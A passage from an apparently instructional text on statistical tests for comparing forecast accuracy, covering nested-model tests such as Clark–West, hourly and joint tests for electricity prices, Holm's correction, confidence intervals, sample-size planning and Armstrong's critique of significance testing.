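Out-of-sample tests offer this protection because estimation error makes large models do worse on new data, but the protection is incomplete because an analyst can also try several dates for splitting the record. Hansen and Timmermann report that this can more than quadruple a 5 per cent rejection rate, and they advise publishing both full-sample and out-of-sample results. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, consider it a stronger argument for out-of-sample tests that they can detect changes in a model's predictive ability over time.

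Diebold is right about power, but the F-test concerns the true coefficients. In the example above, a long enough record would show that the mean is not zero, but a company that refits its model on 25 observations would still do better to forecast zero.

### Allowing for estimated coefficients

In 1996, the economist Kenneth West showed how to use forecasts made with estimated coefficients to test whether two models would be equally accurate at their true coefficients. Clark and McCracken explain that the variance of the average loss difference then has three parts: the long-run variance that would apply if the coefficients were known, the variance from estimating them, and the covariance between these two sources of variation.

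The weight of the estimation part depends on the estimation window. If there are as many forecasts as observations in the first window, the weight is 1 under the fixed scheme, 0.67 under the rolling scheme and 0.61 under the expanding scheme. Re-estimating the coefficients lowers the weight because the estimation errors partly average out.

Both extra parts become negligible if there are far fewer forecasts than observations used for fitting. They also disappear for non-nested models if the analyst uses squared error for both fitting and testing. The ordinary Diebold–Mariano standard error is then valid in large samples. An analyst who fits by least squares but tests absolute errors may need West's correction.

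### Judging the whole method

Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, argue that a forecaster choosing between methods should test each method as a whole, including the estimation procedure and the length of the estimation window. A good model can forecast badly if its coefficients are estimated imprecisely, and the forecaster will never have the true ones. West's test tends to favour a correct model with many coefficients, while theirs may favour a simpler, incorrect model that is easier to estimate.

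Giacomini and White's theory requires an estimation window of limited length, so that estimation error does not vanish as the sample grows. This rules out the expanding scheme, but it lets the test cover nested models and almost any way of fitting them, including Bayesian and non-parametric methods. When the test compares average accuracy, its statistic is the same as Diebold and Mariano's, but a rejection supports a claim about the forecasting method, including its estimation window.

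The fixed scheme needs care, even though its estimation window is limited. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the test statistic grows without limit even though the null is true. Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose a series has mean 0.2 and variance 1, and the analyst estimates the mean once from 25 observations. The expected squared error, averaged over all possible estimates, is 1.04, the same as for a forecast of zero. But if the estimate is 0.3, the expected squared error is 1.01 in every later period, and if it is 0.5, it is 1.09. With enough forecasts, the test will reject in one direction or the other. The result is correct for that set of forecasts but is weak evidence about the method that produced them. The same applies to a neural network that the analyst trains only once.

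Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional test, whose null hypothesis is that nothing known at the forecast origin helps predict which forecast will have the lower loss. The analyst regresses the loss differences on information such as the previous loss difference or the state of the economy. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the analyst can use the regression to choose a method for each new origin. According to *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), some recent studies in that field use this test instead of the Diebold–Mariano test, and it can be run as two one-tailed tests.

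The conditional null is very unlikely to be true, however. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, proved that under squared error it holds only if the expected outcome is always exactly halfway between the two forecasts. So if Morgan Stanley's inflation forecasts had the same conditional expected accuracy as both J.P. Morgan's and Goldman Sachs's, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs would have to issue identical forecasts every month. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, constructed a process that satisfies the null but calls such examples strange. In his simulations with 175 forecasts or fewer, a t-test of this null had power generally well below 25 per cent, so a failure to reject is weak evidence that the null is true.

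The conditional null also justifies a standard error that ignores autocorrelation, which can mislead an analyst who only wants to compare average accuracy. Zhu and Timmermann simulated two equally accurate forecasts with skewed errors, one of them using a 10-observation estimation window. With 100 forecasts, a test at the 5 per cent level rejected 16.8 per cent of the time when the standard error ignored autocorrelation and 15.7 per cent with Newey and West's standard error. A t-test on the averages of two blocks rejected 5.1 per cent of the time, but its one-tailed critical value is 6.3, so it will miss most real differences.

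### Why nested models break the ordinary test

Two models are nested if setting some of the larger model's coefficients to zero gives the smaller model. For example, one model might forecast inflation from its past values, and the other from those values and unemployment. Researchers often compare such models to find out whether the extra predictor improves the forecasts.

Suppose the extra predictor's true coefficient is zero. At the true coefficients, the two models then make identical forecasts, so the loss difference is zero in every period. West's variance is also zero, and the normal approximation fails because it requires dividing by the square root of that variance.

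In practice the larger model estimates the coefficient, gets a value that is not quite zero, and adds noise to its forecasts. Write ŷ₁ and e₁ for the smaller model's forecast and error, and ŷ₂ and e₂ for the larger model's. Then

e₁² − e₂² = 2e₁(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁) − (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)²

If the extra predictor is useless, the smaller model's error is unrelated to the gap between the forecasts, so the first term averages roughly zero. The second term is never positive, so the larger model should have the higher MSE, and a one-tailed test of whether its MSE is lower will reject far too rarely. A longer test period makes this worse because the negative average is estimated more precisely.

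### Clark and West's adjusted difference

Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove the negative term by adding the squared gap back. Their adjusted difference for each period is:

e₁² − [e₂² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²]

Suppose the smaller model forecasts 0, the larger model forecasts 1 and the outcome is 0.4. The errors are 0.4 and −0.6, so the raw difference in squared errors is 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20. The adjustment subtracts the squared gap between the forecasts, which is 1, from the larger model's squared error, so the adjusted difference is 0.16 − (0.36 − 1) = +0.80.

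The adjusted difference equals 2e₁(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁), which here is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. It is positive whenever the larger model moves the forecast toward the outcome, even if it overshoots by a lot. The raw difference is positive only if the larger model's forecast is closer to the outcome, which here would require an outcome above 0.5.

The analyst runs the usual one-tailed test on the adjusted differences, using a critical value of 1.645 at the 5 per cent level and correcting for autocorrelation when forecasting more than one step ahead.

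The test is one-tailed because the models are nested, whatever decision depends on the result. At its true coefficients, the larger model can't be less accurate than the smaller one, because its extra coefficients could be zero. The expected adjusted difference is therefore about zero if the extra predictors are useless and positive if they help. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) uses the test but states the alternative as a difference in either direction. This reduces the test's power to detect an improvement in order to also detect a negative difference, which would have no clear meaning.

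Clark and West checked the test on two kinds of simulated data. One imitated monthly stock returns, with the ratio of dividends to prices as the extra predictor. The other imitated quarterly US output growth, with four lags of an index of economic activity. They varied the estimation scheme, the number of observations used for fitting (80 to 240) and the number of forecasts (40 to 720), and let the variance of returns change over time in some versions. This gave 48 combinations, with 5,000 simulated records each. When the extra predictors were useless, one-tailed tests on one-step forecasts had these median sizes:

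| Stated level | Adjusted difference | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 0.3% |

The adjusted test is slightly conservative, and the raw test almost never rejects. The raw test also misses real effects. In one stock-return design with 360 forecasts, where the dividend ratio did help predict returns, the adjusted test detected this 19 per cent of the time at the 10 per cent level, and the raw test 3 per cent.

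Clark and West have no formal proof that normal critical values are right and rely instead on these simulations and on tables of the statistic's true distribution. The approximation is poor for long horizons and short records. With 120 forecasts made 12 months ahead, the adjusted test at the 10 per cent level rejected a true null 17 to 19 per cent of the time. A bootstrap that simulated data from the smaller model reduced this to 10 to 11 per cent.

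### Useful predictors, worse forecasts

The adjusted test can favour a larger model even when its forecasts were less accurate than the smaller model's. Clark and West forecast US output growth for the 80 quarters from 1985 to 2004, using a rolling estimation window of 67 quarters. The smaller model used only the previous quarter's growth and had an MSE of 3.89. The larger model added an activity index and had an MSE of 3.93, so the RMSE rose from 1.97 to 1.98. The adjusted statistic was still 2.07, significant at the 5 per cent level.

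A weighted average of the two forecasts helps explain both results. Let w be the weight on the larger model's forecast that gives the lowest MSE over the test period. The average adjusted difference is positive if w is above 0, but the average raw difference is positive only if w is above 0.5. Clark and West's published figures imply that w was about 0.48 and that the combined forecast would have had an MSE of about 3.65. The index contained useful information, but the larger model's forecasts responded to it about twice as strongly as they should have. A forecaster could not have known w in advance, and so would not have achieved the full gain.

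A significant Clark–West result is therefore evidence that the extra predictors have some predictive content, but not that the company should replace the smaller model with the larger one. The analyst should report both models' RMSEs beside the test result.

Clark and McCracken's simulations show how large the gap between the two claims can be. They imitated US inflation, with the activity index as the extra predictor, a rolling estimation window of 100 observations and 100 forecasts. They ran one-tailed tests on the raw difference at the 10 per cent level with three sets of critical values:

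| True situation | Critical values for equal models | Critical values for equal methods | Normal critical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The index is useless | 10.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| The index helps just enough to offset the estimation error | 28.7% | 10.0% | 6.3% |

In the second row, the two methods forecast equally well, but a test for equal models rejects 29 per cent of the time. These rejections are correct because the index has a non-zero coefficient, but switching methods because of them would not improve the forecasts.

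Hansen and Timmermann add that compensating larger models for their complexity weakens the protection against data mining. An analyst who tries many predictors and reports the best Clark–West statistic loses much of the benefit of testing on later periods.

In the running example, suppose model B nests model A and their errors have the same sign in every window. The squared gaps between their forecasts then add up to 52, so the adjustment raises the average difference from 4.33 to 8.67 and the test statistic from 0.62 to 1.17, which is still not significant. The adjustment would be larger if the errors had opposite signs in some windows, so the analyst needs the forecasts themselves and not just the sizes of the errors. The adjustment works only for squared error. Because the company wants the forecast with the lower absolute error, it should keep the unadjusted test.

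### Newer tests for nested and overlapping models

Pitarakis (2023), in *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments*, calls Clark and West's statistic the norm in economic applications, but proposes an alternative with a proven normal distribution. The new statistic averages the two models' squared errors over slightly different stretches of the test period, for example all the forecasts for one model and the first 90 per cent for the other. This keeps the variance of the difference between the averages from falling to zero when the models are identical. *New Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy for Factor-Augmented Regressions with Weaker Loadings* (2024) and *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) extend Pitarakis's tests to models whose predictors are estimates, such as an index that summarises many economic series.

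The same collapse can happen when neither model contains the other. If each model has predictors the other lacks, but only the shared predictors are useful, the two models make identical forecasts at the true coefficients. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, handle this by adding a small amount of random noise to the Diebold–Mariano statistic. The noise dominates when the variance collapses and becomes negligible otherwise, so normal critical values work in both cases. Because the noise is random, two analysts with the same data can get different p-values, so the test plan should fix the random seed.

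### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Were these forecasts more accurate, whatever their source? | Paired t-test or Diebold–Mariano test |
| Is this method more accurate on average, with an estimation window of this length? | The same statistic, with a rolling estimation window, as in Giacomini and White |
| Does anything known at the origin predict which forecast will be closer? | Giacomini and White's conditional test |
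| Which of two non-nested models is better at its true coefficients? | AIC or SIC on the full sample, or West's test on the forecasts |
| Do the larger model's extra predictors have any predictive content? | F-test on the full sample, or the one-tailed test of Clark and West on the forecasts |
| Are two models equally accurate at their true coefficients, if they may overlap? | The test of Corradi and colleagues |

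## Testing several hours, horizons or targets

In most European countries, a daily auction sets electricity prices for the following day. Until October 2025, it set one price for each hour, so a forecaster had to issue 24 forecasts at once. It now sets one for each quarter of an hour, but researchers can still average these into hourly prices. A new model may forecast prices better than the old one during the evening peak but worse at night. The analyst can test each hour separately or combine the day's errors into a single test, and many studies do both.

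### One test for each hour

In the hour-by-hour design, the analyst makes 24 series of loss differences, each with one value per day, runs a one-tailed test on each, and counts the hours in which the new model is significantly better. *A distributional modelling approach with application to electricity price forecasting* (2026) sets the horizon to 1 in all its hourly tests because every forecast in a series is one step ahead, so consecutive forecasts don't overlap. Their errors may still be correlated.

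In *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices in Europe*, Lago, De Ridder and colleagues (2017) used this design to test whether French data help to forecast Belgian prices. They trained one neural network on Belgian prices alone and another on Belgian prices, French prices, and forecasts of French demand and generation. Over a test year that began in November 2015, adding the French data cut the average percentage error from 16.0 to 13.2 per cent. One-tailed tests on absolute errors favoured the network with French data at the 5 per cent level for all 24 hours of the day.

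Lago and colleagues then tested a network that forecast both countries' prices together. It was significantly better than the single-country network in seven hours, and tests in the opposite direction found it significantly worse in none. They concluded that it was better for about a third of the prices and "not worse" for the rest. But the lack of a significant difference does not show that it was "not worse", which would require a non-inferiority test.

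They chose one-tailed tests because they wanted to know whether one forecaster was better, not whether the two differed. That explains their interest in one direction, but not why they would treat a large difference in the other direction as no difference, which is Ruxton and Neuhäuser's second condition. They also added tests in the opposite direction, which suggests that such a difference did matter to them.

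### One test for the whole day

Ziel and Weron (2018), in *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures*, introduced a joint test with one loss difference per day:

daily loss difference = sum of A's 24 absolute errors − sum of B's 24 absolute errors

The analyst tests the mean of these daily differences. As with the window averages earlier, correlation within a day does not invalidate the test.

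Lago and colleagues had instead put all the hourly differences in one long sequence and allowed for correlation up to 23 hours apart. This gave p-values of about 10⁻¹¹ for the French data and 0.0095 for the two-country network. The 2020 review *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* warns that such a sequence may not meet the Diebold–Mariano test's assumption of stable autocovariances. Daily sums avoid this problem, which can arise because neighbouring hours do not always share a forecast origin. The last two hours of a day do, for example, but the last hour of one day and the first hour of the next do not.

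The review's formula for squared error takes the square root of each day's sum of squared errors, so it compares models by their average daily RMSE. The model with the lower average daily RMSE can have the higher MSE, as with models X and Y earlier.

Ziel and Weron used both designs on 12 price series, including 11 European series with 1,459 test days each. They compared univariate models, which treat the hourly prices as one long series, with multivariate models, which have separate equations for each hour. In the joint test, the best univariate model was significantly better in four markets and the best multivariate model in four others. Neither was significantly better in the remaining four, including Belgium, where their MAEs were €5.96 and €5.95 per megawatt-hour.

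The hourly tests show that the Belgian near-tie arose because differences between the models cancelled out across hours. The univariate model was significantly better in seven hours and significantly worse in five. Ziel and Weron reasoned that a combination might therefore beat both models, and a simple average of the two forecasts had a lower MAE in all 12 markets, with a significant improvement in eight. The example shows why joint test results should be reported with the hourly results.

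The 2020 review recommends both designs and advises reporting the p-values of both one-tailed tests instead of one two-tailed p-value. The two p-values add up to 1, so a reader can see which model is ahead. Naming a winner whenever either p-value is below 0.05 amounts to a two-tailed test at the 10 per cent level.

Recent studies still follow this approach. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) runs a one-tailed joint test on 730 days, with the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction and a standard error that includes seven lags to allow for weekly patterns. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (Grivas, Mandrup and Sauri, 2026) uses hourly and joint one-tailed tests for six price areas and 1,461 days. Two of its methods, LASSO and Elastic Net, are regressions that shrink the coefficients of less useful variables. Elastic Net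 was significantly better in 23, 21 and 24 hours of the day in three of the areas.

Their main finding is that a third method, boosting with multiple testing (BMT), used far fewer variables than the other two "without any loss of forecasting accuracy". BMT adds one variable at a time and used fewer than nine on average, compared with about 90 to 130 for the others. The accuracy claim is fair on average over the six areas, but in France BMT's MAE was 5.8 per cent higher than Elastic Net's.

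The joint test measures accuracy for the 24 hourly prices, not for the day's average price. If a forecast is €10 too high in one hour and €10 too low in another, the absolute errors add up to €20, but the errors cancel in the daily average. In Germany, Elastic Net had a slightly lower hourly MAE than BMT (€19.84 against €19.95), but BMT was better for the daily average (€14.32 against €14.67). A trader whose contract depends on the daily average should therefore test the errors of that average.

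MAE and RMSE can lead to the same conclusion at some levels of temporal averaging and different conclusions at others. In *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026), a combined forecast of Spanish prices was significantly better than the best individual model at every level from hourly to daily when measured by MAE, but only up to six-hour averages when measured by RMSE.

### How many hours could be luck

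Suppose two models are equally accurate in every hour. Each one-tailed test at the 5 per cent level still has a 5 per cent chance of favouring the new model, so 24 tests produce 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false rejections on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁴ = 0.71

When the models are equally good, an analyst would therefore wrongly report that the new model is "significantly better in some hours" 71 per cent of the time. Also running the 24 tests in the opposite direction raises the chance of at least one false rejection to 92 per cent.

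Hourly tests are rarely independent, because a surprise such as an unexpected drop in wind affects many hours. Chomon and Ziel (2026), in *Networked Spatial Effects in European Electricity Price Forecasting*, found that same-day errors of their hourly models were considerably correlated, especially in neighbouring hours. Correlation does not change the average number of false rejections, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not its parts are related. But it makes false rejections come in groups, so more comparisons have none and some have many. The figures below assume normal test statistics with the same correlation between every pair of hours:

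| Correlation between tests | Average number of false rejections | Chance of at least one | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 71% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 37% | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 20% | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 5% | 24 |

A count of significant hours is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the correlation between the tests. If the models are equally accurate, seven or more significant hours would occur in about one in 8,000 comparisons if the tests are independent, but in about one in 20 if their correlation is 0.5. The seven hours in which the two-country network was significantly more accurate are weaker evidence than they seem, and the p-value of 0.0095 for the whole sequence is more useful.

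The problem grows with the number of prices. European auctions now set 96 prices a day, although Grivas and colleagues averaged the quarter-hourly prices into hourly ones to match their older data. Running 96 tests produces 4.8 false rejections on average. Neighbouring quarter-hours are probably so strongly correlated that the extra tests add little information.

A claim that the new model is better in at least one hour needs a correction, because any of the 24 tests could be significant by chance. A claim that it is better in every hour needs no correction if all 24 tests are significant. If the model is in fact no better in some hour, the test for that hour has at most a 5 per cent chance of being significant, so the chance that all 24 are significant is also at most 5 per cent. All 24 tests were significant for the French data, so that result stands without a correction.

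### Holm's correction

To name the particular hours in which a model is better, the analyst can use Holm's correction, which keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below 5 per cent. It has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on down to 1.
3. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, raise it to match. Cap all values at 1.
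4. Reject the null hypotheses whose adjusted values are below 0.05.

Suppose an analyst divides the day into four parts and gets these invented one-tailed p-values:

| Part of the day | p-value | Multiplied by | Result | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 0.004 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Morning | 0.015 | 3 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Afternoon | 0.030 | 2 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Night | 0.040 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.060 |

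All four p-values were below 0.05 before the correction, but only those for the evening and morning still are. The older Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by 4, and only the evening p-value would stay below 0.05.

Holm's correction keeps the probability of any false rejection at or below 0.05. Suppose k of the null hypotheses are true. When the first of these is rejected, the multiplier is at least k because none of the k has been rejected yet, so that hypothesis's p-value must be below 0.05/k. Each true null has at most a 0.05/k probability of producing such a p-value, so the probability that at least one does is at most 0.05. The argument does not assume independence, so the correction is valid for correlated hours.

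Ning and Zhu (2026), in *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?*, applied the correction to forecasts of Australian electricity prices. They tested whether information that a language model extracted from news articles improved on simply counting the articles. The study has 9,720 forecasts, but the tests treat each of the 135 days as one observation. Two ways of representing the news gave two-tailed p-values of 0.043 and 0.558. The first made the forecasts worse, with an MAE 11 per cent higher. Holm's correction doubles its p-value to 0.086, so this loss of accuracy is no longer significant, and leaves the second p-value unchanged.

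The correction reduces power. With 24 hours, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/24 = 0.0021 before the analyst can reject any null hypothesis. A model with a small advantage in every hour might fail all 24 corrected tests and still pass the joint test. It therefore makes sense to use the joint test to decide whether to replace a model, and the corrected hourly tests to identify the hours in which the new model is better.

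### Several horizons

An analyst who forecasts inflation one, two, three and four quarters ahead has a similar choice. The simplest joint test averages the loss differences at all horizons for each target period. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) does this for eight horizons and runs a Diebold–Mariano test on the yearly averages. It has to exclude years with a missing horizon, which leaves 33 years.

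An average can hide a pattern that matters to the user. Suppose the mean loss differences between models A and B are these:

| Quarters ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss minus B's | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 |

With enough data, a one-tailed test on the average will favour B. A company that sets its budget a year ahead should still keep A, because A is better four quarters ahead. Another company might use B for the first two quarters and A for the rest, but it should check that split on new data if the idea came from these results.

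A different joint test has the null hypothesis that the models are equally accurate at every horizon. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (2020) gives a statistic for testing the same hypothesis across several countries. It combines the squared mean differences, allows for their correlations, and has a chi-square distribution in large samples. If B is more accurate at one horizon (t = 2.5) and less accurate at another (t = −2.5), and the two differences are uncorrelated, the statistic is 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5 and the p-value is 0.002. If both differences have the same standard error, their average is zero and its one-tailed p-value is 0.5. The chi-square test detects that the models differ in accuracy, but it isn't directional, so it can't show that B is better.

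To claim that B is better at every horizon, the analyst can require a significant one-tailed result at each. The economist Rogier Quaedvlieg's test of uniform superiority also depends on B's weakest horizon, because it compares the smallest t statistic with a bootstrap critical value. *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022) uses a version of this test to compare many models at once.

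A model may also be more accurate than its rival in only part of the record. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) notes that tests of average accuracy can miss such episodes. Its one-tailed "scan" test searches many time intervals and horizons for a stretch in which the new method did better. The null hypothesis is that the new method is no better in any month at any horizon, and the bootstrap critical value accounts for the search.

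### Models picked from many candidates

All these p-values are valid only if the analyst chose the two models before seeing their test errors. If the new model is the best of many candidates on the test data, part of its lead is probably luck, and an ordinary test will produce false positives too often. Ziel and Weron considered 58 models and picked their two finalists by accuracy in the test period.

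Chomon and Ziel forecast prices in 39 European zones with data from neighbouring zones up to five steps away. For each zone, they report the distance that gave the lowest error in the test period. Zero was an option, so the chosen model could never do worse than the same model without neighbours. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gain in Portugal, where the MAE fell by 16 per cent, but it could explain the 0.5 per cent fall in northern Norway.

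The simplest remedy is to choose the candidate on an earlier period and test it once on later data. If that would leave too little data, several tests allow for the search. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, explains what each can establish:

| Method | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| White's reality check | At least one candidate is better than the established model |
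| Hansen's test of superior predictive ability | The same, with more power and less influence from poor candidates |
| Romano and Wolf's stepwise test | Which candidates are better than the established model |
| Model confidence set | Which models could still be the best, with no established model needed |

Extreme errors, such as those from price spikes, can make these tests unreliable too. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) modifies Hansen's test to handle loss differences with infinite variance, and gets its critical values by recalculating the statistic on shorter stretches of the record.

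## Judging the size, certainty and stability of a gain

A small p-value does not mean a large improvement. With 10,000 independent windows as variable as those in the running example, cutting the MAE from 5.50 to 5.45 would probably be significant at the 5 per cent level, while even a cut to 4.60 would not be significant with twelve windows. The analyst should therefore report the size of the gain and a range of values that the data support.

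### The gain and its interval

Model B's MAE is 1.00 unit lower than model A's, or 18 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference uses the standard error from the paired t-test and the two-tailed critical value:

1.00 ± 2.20 × 0.55 = −0.21 to 2.21

If the analyst repeated the comparison on many new sets of twelve windows, about 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true expected difference. If each unit of error costs £1, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 21p to a saving of £2.21 per window from switching to B.

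This 95 per cent interval contains zero even though the one-tailed test rejected equal accuracy, because it leaves 2.5 per cent on each side and so corresponds to a two-tailed test at the 5 per cent level. The 90 per cent interval, 0.01 to 1.99, leaves 5 per cent on each side, which matches the one-tailed test, and it just excludes zero. An analyst who reports a one-tailed p-value of 0.048 beside a 95 per cent interval should explain why the two seem to contradict each other.

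The interval depends on the same assumptions as the test. If the forecasts are for two periods ahead, the Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold correction raises the standard error from 0.55 to 0.79 and widens the 95 per cent interval to [−0.73, 2.73].

Dividing the ends of the original interval by A's MAE gives a range of −4 to 40 per cent, but this treats A's MAE as exact, although it is estimated from the same twelve windows. A better method is to test each percentage in turn. To check whether the data are compatible with a 30 per cent reduction, for example, the analyst multiplies A's absolute errors by 0.70 and runs a two-tailed paired test against B's. The interval contains every percentage that the test does not reject, which here runs from a 4 per cent increase in MAE to a 45 per cent reduction.

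The same method gives an interval for the relative change in RMSE, which the test on squared errors could not provide directly. The analyst finds the interval for the ratio of the two MSEs and takes the square root of each end. B's RMSE was 7 per cent lower, with an interval from a 14 per cent increase to a 52 per cent reduction.

A short report could read: "Over twelve windows, model B's forecasts missed by 4.50 units on average and model A's by 5.50, a reduction of 1.00 unit or 18 per cent (90 per cent interval 0.01 to 1.99 units; one-tailed p = 0.048)."

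### How many windows a comparison needs

Before starting a comparison, the analyst can estimate how many windows it will take to detect a given gain. For a one-tailed test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the approximate number is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × variance of the loss differences / gain²

The 0.842 is the value that a standard normal variable stays below 80 per cent of the time. With a variance of 3.64 and a gain of 1.00, n is 22.5, so the test needs 23 windows. Allowing for the t distribution raises this to the 24 given earlier.

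If the loss differences are correlated across windows, the formula should use their long-run variance. Suppose they follow a first-order autoregression, with a correlation of 0.35 between adjacent windows, 0.35² between windows two apart, and so on. The long-run variance is then (1 + 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) = 2.08 times the ordinary variance, and the test needs 47 windows. With monthly windows, that is almost four years instead of two.

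Halving the assumed gain quadruples the number of windows needed, to 90 if they are independent and 187 if they are correlated. The gain observed in a short record is a poor guide to what to assume. If B's true advantage is 0.5 units and the standard error is 0.55, the test rejects only when the observed advantage is at least 0.99, so every significant result would be about double the true advantage or more. It is safer to plan for the smallest gain that would change the company's decision.

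Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, worked out how large a reduction in MSE has to be before it is significant. Ashley simulated pairs of error series with equal variances and found the ratio of sample variances that chance exceeds 5 per cent of the time. Converted into reductions in MSE, the results for normal errors are:

| Correlation between the models' errors | Correlation between successive errors | 20 forecasts | 40 | 80 | 160 |
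|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 49% | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 34% | 26% | 19% | 14% |

Ashley concludes that a 20 per cent reduction in MSE, or about 11 per cent in RMSE, typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant. Many improvements that researchers would be pleased to report are therefore too small to confirm with a short series of forecasts. Ashley also says that 80 forecasts with uncorrelated errors require a 45 per cent reduction, but this overstates the requirement. The critical ratio of the larger variance to the smaller is 1.45, which is a reduction of 31 per cent.

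The figures in the table are also minimums. A model whose true improvement equals the listed figure would reach significance only about half the time.

### No significant difference is not equality

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) compared forecasts of the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It tested two kinds of recurrent neural network, which process a series one day at a time, against a naive forecast of no change. For each kind, it averaged the forecasts of ten networks. The results below cover 966 test days. The intervals are new calculations from the published test statistics, and they treat the no-change forecast's RMSE as exact.

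| Forecast | RMSE (index points) | Two-tailed p-value | 95% interval for the change in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 53.16 | – | – |
| Long short-term memory networks | 53.90 | 0.178 | −0.6% to +3.4% |
| Simple recurrent networks | 53.71 | 0.250 | −0.7% to +2.8% |

Neither difference is significant. Sitaula and Opitz warn that the test lacked the power to show a difference, so the result does not mean the networks were as accurate as the no-change forecast. If the true gap for the first kind of network equals the observed gap, a two-tailed test would need about 4,200 trading days, or more than 16 years, to reach 80 per cent power.

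However, the intervals support a stronger conclusion than "not significant", because they make an improvement of even 1 per cent unlikely, while a loss of about 3 per cent remains possible. Sitaula and Opitz describe how published studies can seem to beat the no-change forecast by 30 or 40 per cent, for example by smoothing the outcomes before scoring the forecasts. Gains that large are far outside both intervals. The networks also had an advantage, because Sitaula and Opitz chose the two designs by their errors on the same test days. This is enough evidence for a trader to decide against paying for such a network.

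### Armstrong's case against significance tests

Some forecasting researchers would report the gain and its interval but leave out the test. Armstrong (2007), in *Significance Tests Harm Progress in Forecasting*, argues that researchers should never use significance tests to report scientific findings, even when they run the tests correctly. Eleven of the twelve papers in one 2005 issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting* used significance tests.

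Armstrong cites evidence that researchers and journal reviewers misinterpret significance tests, and that journals are reluctant to publish results that are not significant. Armstrong also objects to the tests themselves. Their null hypotheses are often claims that nobody believes, such as that car prices have no effect on car sales, so researchers learn nothing by rejecting them. A significant result can also make researchers think they have finished before they have asked how large the effect is.

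Significance tests can also make forecasts worse. Armstrong cites Goodwin and Lawton's simulation of people whose forecasts were systematically too high or too low. Correcting the forecasts only when the bias was statistically significant gave less accurate results than correcting them every time.

Armstrong's main example is the M3 competition, a large comparison of forecasting methods published in 2000. Its organisers concluded that a combination of three methods was more accurate than the methods it combined, because its error was 4.7 per cent lower than that of the typical method among the three. In 2005, Koning, Franses, Hibon and Stekler applied significance tests to four of the competition's conclusions and disagreed with two. They wrote that the superiority of the combination "has not been proven".

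According to Armstrong, they had tested a different claim. Their null hypothesis compared the combination with all of its components, including the best one. That comparison matters only to a forecaster who already knows which method will be best. Other forecasters need to know whether combining beats picking a method without that knowledge. Armstrong lists 30 earlier comparisons in which it always did, reducing error by 12.5 per cent on average.

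Armstrong is right about the mismatch, but the 30 wins out of 30 are less impressive than they look, because the absolute or squared error of a simple average of forecasts can never exceed the average of the components' errors. Suppose one forecast is 4 too low and another is 2 too high. Their average is 1 too low, while their average miss is 3. If both are too low, by 4 and by 2, their average is 3 too low and their average miss is also 3. When "typical" means the components' average error, a significance test is pointless because the direction of the result is mathematically certain and only the size of the gain is in doubt. There is no such guarantee when comparing model A with model B.

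The other disputed conclusion was that the choice of accuracy measure affects which method comes out best. Koning and colleagues found significant agreement between the measures, and Armstrong worries that readers will conclude that the choice matters little. That worry is reasonable, because significant agreement shows only that the rankings are more alike than expected by chance. The *QuitoBench* results showed that two measures can agree well overall and still often give different winners on individual series.

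Armstrong would replace tests with effect sizes, confidence intervals, replications and meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Effect sizes can mislead when they appear alone, as they do in the table of 30 comparisons. The table has no confidence intervals, and its average gives a study with 7 forecasts the same weight as one with 6,560. The small study's 21 per cent gain could be largely luck.

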